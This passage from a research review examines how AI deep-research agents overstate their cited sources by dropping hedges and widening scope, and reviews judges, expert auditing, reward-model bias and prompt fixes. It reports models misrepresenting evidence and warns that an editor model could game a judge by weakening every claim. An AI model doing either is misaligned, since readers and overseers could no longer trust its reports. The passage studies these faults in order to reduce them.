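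Errors of this size also make reports look more alike. If the judge is right with probability $a$ whether or not a claim has full support, a report with a true strict rate of $F$ will receive an average measured rate of

$$Fa + (1 - F)(1 - a).$$

With $a = 0.81$, report A's 60% falls to about 56% and B's 50% stays the same, so the gap between them shrinks from ten points to about six.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with people. Jeong's two model judges, GLM-5.1 and Opus 4.7, had a kappa of 0.755 on whether a citation was unsupported. Jeong, who is not a medical expert, then labelled 50 citations without seeing the models' verdicts. The sample deliberately included many rejections and disagreements. Jeong found 6 citations unsupported, while GLM-5.1 found 18 and Opus 4.7 found 11. Jeong's kappa was only 0.29 with GLM-5.1 and 0.51 with Opus 4.7. The models may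 have been too strict, or Jeong, as a non-expert, may have accepted some papers because they were on the right topic. Only experts could settle which.

### Experts make mistakes too

Huang and colleagues tested whether experts could provide reliable labels. This was harder than checking a quotation, because the experts had to compare each claim with the wider scientific literature. PhD-level specialists proposed research questions in their own fields and chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the rest, and these made up a quarter of the items.

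One in five of the hidden claims was supported. The researchers made the others by adding errors to real sentences, such as reversing cause and effect, dropping a qualifier or extending a finding to another field. The specialists, working alone, labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Labelling every claim unsupported would have scored 80%, assuming that the scoring accepted any negative label. On the same assumption, the specialists missed roughly 25% to 50% of the planted errors.

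To improve the labels, the researchers used a procedure called Audit-then-Score, which treats each label as open to revision:

1. Each claim starts with a label and a written reason for it.
2. A model checks the claims. Where it disagrees with a label, it proposes a new one and gives its evidence.
3. An auditor compares the two reasons and accepts the proposal if its evidence is stronger.
4. The researchers update the labels, and only then score the model against them.

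Over four rounds, specialists audited proposals from increasingly capable models, and accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. The revision rule alone doesn't explain the gain, because the specialists also had more evidence and another look at each claim. Still, the result suggests that experts are better at settling a specific, documented disagreement than at finding every error unaided.

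In this procedure, an auditor could accept a persuasive but wrong argument and so raise the model's score. The hidden claims help to detect this. Anyone quoting a score also needs to name the version of the labels, since a later revision could change the score.

A checking team can adopt the main idea without building a benchmark. Each verdict needs a short reason and the passage it is based on. A second checker or a model can then look for verdicts to challenge. A person should settle disputes, starting with those about central claims.

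### Testing a judge for lost hedges and wider scope

A judge can do well overall and still miss the faults that make an accurate quotation misleading. The agreement figures from Fan, Narayanan Venkit and their colleagues combine all kinds of claims, so they don't show how often a judge accepts a claim that omits the source's hedge or population. The errors planted in Huang and colleagues' study include both faults, but the 60.8% and 90.9% figures cover every type of error.

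A builder can measure this directly. The test starts with about 100 claims that two people agree are fully supported, and a copy of each with one change, such as replacing "may lower" with "lowers" or "adults aged 65 to 74" with "adults". Two people should confirm that the evidence no longer fully supports each altered copy. The judge then receives the originals and the copies in random order, with the same evidence.

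The judge's miss rate is the share of altered claims it still rates as fully supported. The builder should calculate this rate separately for hedges and for scope. The false alarm rate is the share of original claims the judge rates as less than fully supported. Both rates matter because a judge that rejected every claim would have a miss rate of zero.

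## Why models overstate and what reduces it

A report can start to overstate its sources at several stages. The user may ask for a winner, the agent may see only a snippet of a page it cites, and the model may have learned in training to write confidently. Researchers have counted how often agents open the pages they cite and measured how hedged answers are scored in training. Neither measurement shows what caused a particular overstated sentence. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Singha Roy and colleagues varied the material and instructions given to two models.

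### Questions that ask for a winner

Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more smoothing when a question required the agent to choose between two approaches, such as "Which paradigm between RL and distillation appears more promising and why?" The "why" prompts the agent to give reasons for one side only, and an agent that replied "the evidence doesn't favour either" might seem to have dodged the question.

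The idea that asking for a winner makes models overstate is still a conjecture. People may ask for a winner mostly on topics where the evidence is mixed, and models could smooth over more disagreements on those topics however the question is worded. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give a model the same documents and ask it both which method is better and a more neutral question, such as "In which settings has each method done better, and where do the studies disagree?"

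Rewording a question takes little effort, so it is worth doing even without that test, though it won't always help. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna was asked only to analyse the differences between two papers, LIMO and s1, which both describe training a model to reason from a small number of examples. Luna still concluded that LIMO "appears stronger in broad benchmark performance", and the judge gave this a 4. A user who has to choose can ask for a recommendation and the conditions that would change it.

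### Pages cited but not opened

An agent can cite a page after seeing only the snippet in its search results. The snippets Luna received had a median length of 585 characters, shorter than most abstracts. Singha Roy and colleagues checked how often each system opened the pages it cited. The table gives the results for ResearcherBench, with each system's average smoothing score.

| System | Cited links opened | Average smoothing score |
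|---|---|---|
| QUEST | 73.8% | 2.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.7% | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.2% | 1.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.3% | 2.52 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.9% | 2.36 |
| DR Tulu | 0.5% | 2.57 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Not visible | 3.27 |

Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited, and none for 45 of its 65 reports. Sonnet 5 opened 34 of the 1,458 it cited, and none for 44 of its 65 reports. The share of cited documents opened was mostly lower on the other question sets, falling to 8.9% for Luna on one of them and to 29.4% for QUEST.

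These figures suggest that some smoothing happens because the agent never read the limit. A result such as "no benefit in patients under 50" may appear only in the body of a paper, and an agent that has seen only 585 characters would miss it.

But the figures for the Claude models don't show how much those models read. Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so the researchers couldn't tell how much text each search returned. They counted a page as opened only when the model fetched it in full. Sonnet 5 may have seen long passages from many of the 98% of its cited documents that weren't counted as opened.

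Opening cited pages isn't enough to prevent overstatement. QUEST opened far more of its cited pages than any other system, yet smoothed about as much as Sonnet 5. When QUEST visits a page, another model, GPT-5-mini, reads it and returns selected evidence and a short summary based on a goal set by QUEST. If the goal is to find evidence that a method works, the extract may leave out the settings in which the method failed. Builders who use reader agents can reduce this risk by having them also return limits and contrary results, whatever the goal.

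In the table, the two OpenAI models open more pages than the Claude models and smooth less. This is only weak evidence that reading more reduces smoothing, because the systems also use different models and search tools. More searching is not a substitute for more reading, since Onweller and colleagues found that citations became less accurate as the number of tool calls rose.

### What training rewards

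Training on people's preferences could teach a language model to drop hedges if raters tend to prefer confident answers. Developers usually do this training after the model has learned to predict text. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A common variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model and could have the same effect.

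Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this as one reason why newer models overgeneralized more. They also suggest that fine-tuning may overwrite skills a model learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. They tested neither idea. They point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then available only as a research preview, overgeneralized less than most of the other new models, which is what we would expect if the final stages of development caused the problem. But one model is weak evidence, and a preview may have had as much preference training as a finished product.

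There is more direct evidence about reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets out how an unbiased reward model should rank four kinds of answer, provided it is capable of the task. Let $C$ be a correct answer and $I$ an incorrect one, and let $+U$ mean that the answer expresses uncertainty. The rewards should then satisfy

$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I).$$

A wrong answer should therefore score at least as well with a hedge as without one. But all the reward models tested significantly preferred the wrong answer without the hedge. The researchers also developed a correction that significantly reduced this bias in every model. It made the models favour uncertain wording more in general, although the strength of the preference varied with how uncertain each model was. A developer who used such a correction would have to check that the resulting model didn't hedge too much.

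*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express doubt in words, describes similar results. In one earlier study, models rarely marked how certain they were. When they did, they used words that strengthen a statement, such as "certainly", more often than words that weaken it, such as "perhaps". This tendency was weaker in models without preference training. The study's reward models scored plain statements above strengthened ones and gave weakened statements negative scores. A later study found a bias towards high certainty in both a reward model and a language model trained with DPO.

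The high scores for plain statements fit the errors described in earlier sections. A model that changes "may lower" to "lowers" has removed a hedge without adding a word like "certainly".

The habit may come from training data as well as from raters. The review also counted certainty markers in several training datasets and found that strengthening words were in the majority in all but one. A model could therefore learn to prefer them by imitation, before any rater had seen its answers. *Less is More* (2026), which is about choosing training data for summarizers of biomedical papers, uses author-written abstracts as training targets and warns that a model may learn any inaccuracy or slanted interpretation they contain. It doesn't measure this effect, but the warning is reasonable given how often abstracts contain spin.

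Two further studies followed open models through successive stages of training, with differing results. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined two model families, based on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, and the Llama family also had reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. At each stage, the models assigned more probability to their preferred first token. The paper concludes that this kind of training inherently produces confident errors. But it measured the models' internal probabilities, which can differ from the certainty their text expresses, as when a model assigns a high probability to the word "may".

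*Stick to What You Know* (2026) found that later training made OLMo 3 7B, an open model with a public version from each stage, more reliable. After DPO, the model produced more supported claims than after supervised fine-tuning and declined to answer more often. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of its claims that were supported. This is evidence that preference training doesn't have to make a model less reliable, although the study measured factual accuracy, not whether a model preserves a source's hedges.

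It is fairly well established that reward models can penalise hedging, but whether this makes research reports overstate their sources is still conjecture. To test it, someone could train two copies of a model, one with an ordinary reward model and one with a reward model corrected for this penalty, then have both write reports from the same documents and compare the conclusions.

Readers may share some of the reward models' bias toward unhedged claims. Participants in Peters and colleagues' study found hedged conclusions slightly less credible than generic ones, though most chose "suggests" when asked for the best wording. A developer could ask raters to compare each answer with its source before choosing, which would give them a reason to prefer the more careful answer. But most people who build or use a deep research agent can't change its training. They can only change what they give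 the model and what they ask it to do.

### The experiment with documents and instructions

Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 answer 61 ResearcherBench questions under four conditions. In the original condition, each model searched the web and wrote a report. In the second, it also received instructions on how strongly to state its conclusions. In the third, the researchers turned off web search and gave the model the full text of every document cited in its original report. In the fourth, it received both the documents and the instructions.

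The original prompt asked for a structured report with a citation for every factual claim, and told the model to be precise and analytical. The added instructions explained that readers would rely on the report to learn what the evidence did and did not establish. They then told the model to:

- state the setting or conditions behind each result and not generalize beyond them
- say openly when sources disagree, without quietly picking a side
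- avoid merging separate findings into a conclusion stronger than the sources establish
- use conclusive language only when the sources clearly justify it
- say so when the sources don't support a conclusion

The first, third and fourth instructions correspond to the patterns that the researchers call scope expansion, unsupported composition and premature closure.

The table gives the average smoothing score and the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

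| What the model received | Luna: average | Luna: 3 or more | Sonnet 5: average | Sonnet 5: 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1.95 | 29% | 2.54 | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 1.88 | 26% | 2.23 | 44% |
| Documents | 1.80 | 23% | 2.38 | 51% |
| Documents and instructions | 1.52 | 12% | 1.78 | 25% |

Together, the two changes removed more than half of the material smoothing in both models. Luna's reports went from about two materially smoothed conclusions each to fewer than one, and Sonnet 5's from about four to one and a half. Scores of 4 or 5 fell from 3.4% to 0.5% for Luna and from 6.1% to 2.2% for Sonnet 5.

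Together, the two changes lowered the share by more than the sum of their separate reductions. For Luna, the instructions alone lowered it by 3.7 percentage points and the documents alone by 6.0, a total of 9.7, while both together lowered it by 17.3. For Sonnet 5, the separate reductions add up to 26.9 points, and the combined reduction was 35.8. Luna's separate reductions could partly be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals of the averages overlap with the original's. The combined reduction is too large to be explained by chance in both models.

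Singha Roy and colleagues' explanation is that a model can follow such instructions only if it has the evidence it needs. A model told to state the conditions of a result has to know what they were. On its own, this doesn't explain why instructions without documents helped Sonnet 5 much more than Luna, even though Sonnet 5 opened fewer pages. Anthropic's search tool may have already shown Sonnet 5 more of each page, or Sonnet 5 may have started with more unjustified confidence.

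The experiment has some limits. Besides changing how much text the model could read, supplying the documents meant that the model no longer had to search, worked from sources an earlier search had chosen, and was told to use no other evidence. Any of these changes could have helped. The instructions also resemble the judge's criteria, so a model that followed them was likely to score well with that judge. The researchers report no human scores for the new reports, and all the questions came from one benchmark.

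The remedy also adds work, because the model has to process the full text of every cited document. An agent could avoid some of that work by opening only the sources behind its main conclusions, but the experiment didn't test that.

### How the conclusions changed

One question was how a system that keeps learning new tasks can preserve what it learned before. Such a system stores its knowledge in numerical parameters, and training on a new task can overwrite them. Some methods freeze the important parameters, while others only make them harder to change.

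In its original report, the model recommended the second approach and ruled out the first. It wrote, "Protection should be soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen". Its reason was that enough contrary evidence might justify changing even an important parameter. The judge gave this a 4 because the cited documents contained evidence that freezing and other non-probabilistic methods work.

Given the documents and instructions, the model wrote that a system should protect useful parameters from destructive updates, and listed ways to do this, including frozen columns, masks, structural isolation and softer constraints. This conclusion scored 1. It keeps the idea that old knowledge needs protection but no longer rejects methods that the sources support.

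Singha Roy and colleagues describe the central takeaway as unchanged. That is true of the need for protection, but the new version omits the original's guidance on which kind to choose, so someone designing a system would have to find out when each method works best. This omission doesn't lower the judge's score, which measures faithfulness to the evidence, not usefulness.

Other examples show smaller corrections. Luna was asked how federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place, could overcome barriers in healthcare. Luna originally called a layered combination of safeguards the "most credible approach", and this answer scored 3. With the documents and instructions, Luna called the layered approach the "strongest" but added that the documents didn't show that it eliminated either the technical or the legal barriers, and this answer scored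 1. The added limit is useful, but "strongest" is still a comparison, and a strict reader might want evidence that someone had compared the alternatives.

The comparison of LIMO and s1 got worse when Luna was given the instructions as well as the documents. With the documents alone, Luna wrote that the two papers had evaluated their models differently, so their scores didn't establish which was better. This answer scored 1. With the instructions added, Luna called LIMO "the more explanatory and curation-focused paper", which scored 3. The researchers chose these examples by hand, so they don't show how often this happens, but they do show that a conclusion can get worse even when the average improves.

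### Why asking for accuracy once backfired

These results seem to conflict with Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that asking for accuracy made most models' summaries broader. Their models had the whole abstract or article, so missing text can't explain the difference. The fairest comparison is therefore with the reports that Luna and Sonnet 5 wrote from full documents, where adding instructions roughly halved the share of materially smoothed conclusions.

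The two experiments differ in at least four other ways:

- **Wording:** The earlier prompt only prohibited inaccuracies, while the later instructions named particular faults to avoid.
- **Task:** The earlier models summarised one text at a time, while the later ones had to reach a conclusion from many documents.
- **Models:** Luna and Sonnet 5 are newer than all the earlier models, which didn't all respond alike.
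- **Measure:** Peters and Chin-Yee's coders looked at the form of a statement, while SmoothScore's judge looks at the evidence for it.

Because of the last difference, the two methods could disagree about the same sentence. Peters and Chin-Yee would count "Drug X lowers the risk of stroke in adults aged 65 to 74" as a generalized conclusion because it is in the present tense, but SmoothScore's judge might well accept it. Neither experiment isolates the difference that matters most. A study could do so by giving the same models both sets of instructions on both tasks and scoring every text with both methods.

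The wording is the easiest of the four to change. A specific instruction such as "keep the age range" is clearer than "be accurate", which leaves the model to guess what to do. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) includes a detailed prompt for summarising one paper. It instructs the model to keep the force of hedged statements (for example, not to turn "may be associated with" into "causes"), to include sample sizes and confidence intervals, and not to use words such as "breakthrough" unless the original paper uses them. A builder could start with similar instructions and test them against a plain request for a summary, using the model that will write the finished reports.

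### Asking for quotations that cover the whole claim

A better-supported conclusion can still come with a poor quotation. Zhang and colleagues reran all fourteen models with one instruction changed. The prompt now asked for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes" instead of a short verbatim passage.

Strict support rose for every model, by an average of 11.3 percentage points. The certified claim rate rose for thirteen of the fourteen models. The table shows some of the changes.

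| Model | Original prompt | Stricter prompt | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.3% | 78.6% | +18.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.1% | 54.0% | +16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 88.2% | +12.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.3% | 88.6% | +10.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 66.8% | 67.9% | +1.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.2% | 8.3% | −4.8 |

GPT-4.1-mini's rate of overstated claims with accurate quotations fell under the stricter prompt because fewer of its claims had a valid verbatim quotation (21.1%, down from 36.3%). A stricter prompt can evidently make a weak model worse at other parts of the task.

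The certified claim rate rose by an average of 9.1 points between the first run of the old prompt and a single run of the new one. Most models did better in the old prompt's second and third runs than in its first. Compared with the average of all three runs, the gain is about 7.4 points, and Opus 5's gain falls from 16.9 points to 12.8.

The new wording improved the results but made quotations about 27% longer. It also removed the word "short", so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from asking for complete support and how much from allowing longer quotations.

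This prompt deals mainly with missing evidence. A model can satisfy it by quoting more or by claiming less, and the longer quotations suggest that models relied at least partly on quoting more. The calibration instructions and the quotation prompt address different faults, so using both makes sense. Nobody appears to have tested them together in these experiments, so a builder should check that neither weakens the other.

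### Repairing a flagged claim

Even with the documents and instructions, 12% of Luna's conclusions and 25% of Sonnet 5's needed more than an added caveat. A checker who finds such a claim has four main choices, which the table applies to the invented report's conclusion that Drug X is an effective way to prevent stroke in people with high blood pressure.

| Repair | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
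| Narrow the claim | "Drug X lowered the risk of stroke in adults aged 65 to 74 with high blood pressure." | Other readers get no answer |
| Add evidence | The original conclusion, with a pooled analysis that covers adults of all ages | More to read and check, and the evidence may not exist |
| State the disagreement | "Strokes were less common with Drug X in a trial of people aged 65 to 74. A trial in people under 50 found no difference." | A longer text, and the reader has to weigh the results |
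| Delete the claim | Nothing | The report may no longer answer its question |

Narrowing a claim adds few words and is often the best repair when one missing limit explains the problem. It works best with a specific limit. The "may" in "Drug X may prevent stroke in people with high blood pressure" doesn't tell readers that the doubt concerns younger patients. Hedging every sentence this way would also make it hard to see which findings are uncertain. This risk is real, as Liao and colleagues found that GPT-6-astra softened more than a third of the claims it revised.

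**Adding evidence** keeps the claim at full strength, but only if the evidence exists. Zhang and colleagues' search found missing support for 87% to 98% of the claims it covered, depending on the model. Those models had already read the relevant guideline sections. An agent that has seen only snippets may have guessed the missing detail, so a search is less likely to find support for it. The checker also has to read each added source as carefully as the first.

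**Stating the disagreement** is the most informative fix when sources differ on something that matters to readers. It doesn't have to make a report much longer. In Singha Roy and colleagues' experiment, reports written from full documents were 1.6 times as long as the originals for Luna and 1.2 times as long for Sonnet 5. With the instructions added, they were 1.4 and 1.3 times as long, so most of the extra length came with the documents. The writer should also say which evidence is stronger, because presenting one weak study alongside several good ones can make a fairly settled question look open.

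The writer also should not explain the disagreement without evidence. The two trials of Drug X might have had different results because their participants differed in age, or because the second trial was too small to detect a benefit. Writing "Drug X works only in older people" would therefore be another overstatement.

**Deleting** suits a detail that no source supports and no reader needs. For a main conclusion, it is better to say that the cited evidence doesn't settle the question. Deleting a caveat or a null result can make the surrounding claims too strong. The reports written with documents and instructions had fewer main conclusions than the originals, by 9% for Luna and 10% for Sonnet 5, so the improvement didn't depend on leaving most of them out.

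### Training and automatic editing

Developers can also try to build these habits into a model. The correction in *One Bias After Another* directly targets certainty, but it was designed for reward models that compare correct and incorrect answers. A report writer needs the finer skill of matching each source's certainty.

*Stick to What You Know* describes a method called Recall Rewrite, which trains a model on examples adjusted to fit what it already knows. When applied to the base version of OLMo 3 7B, the method produced a higher share of supported claims than any of the official versions, with about as many supported claims in total, so the improvement didn't come just from saying less. The researchers leave open whether the method would add to the gains from reinforcement learning. It is also unclear whether a similar method would teach a model to preserve the study population and hedges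 of a source it has been given.

An editing step after the report is written is easier to build. A judge such as SmoothScore's could flag conclusions that score 3 or more, and a second model could revise them using the cited evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues' revision test didn't measure how much smoothing such a step would remove.

An automatic editor could easily learn to satisfy the judge by weakening every claim. To detect this, the builder can run the editor on the claims used to test whether the judge notices lost hedges and widened scope, then count how many sound claims the editor changes and how many altered ones it repairs. It is best for a different model or a person to score the results, because an editor guided by one judge may learn to make errors that judge misses.
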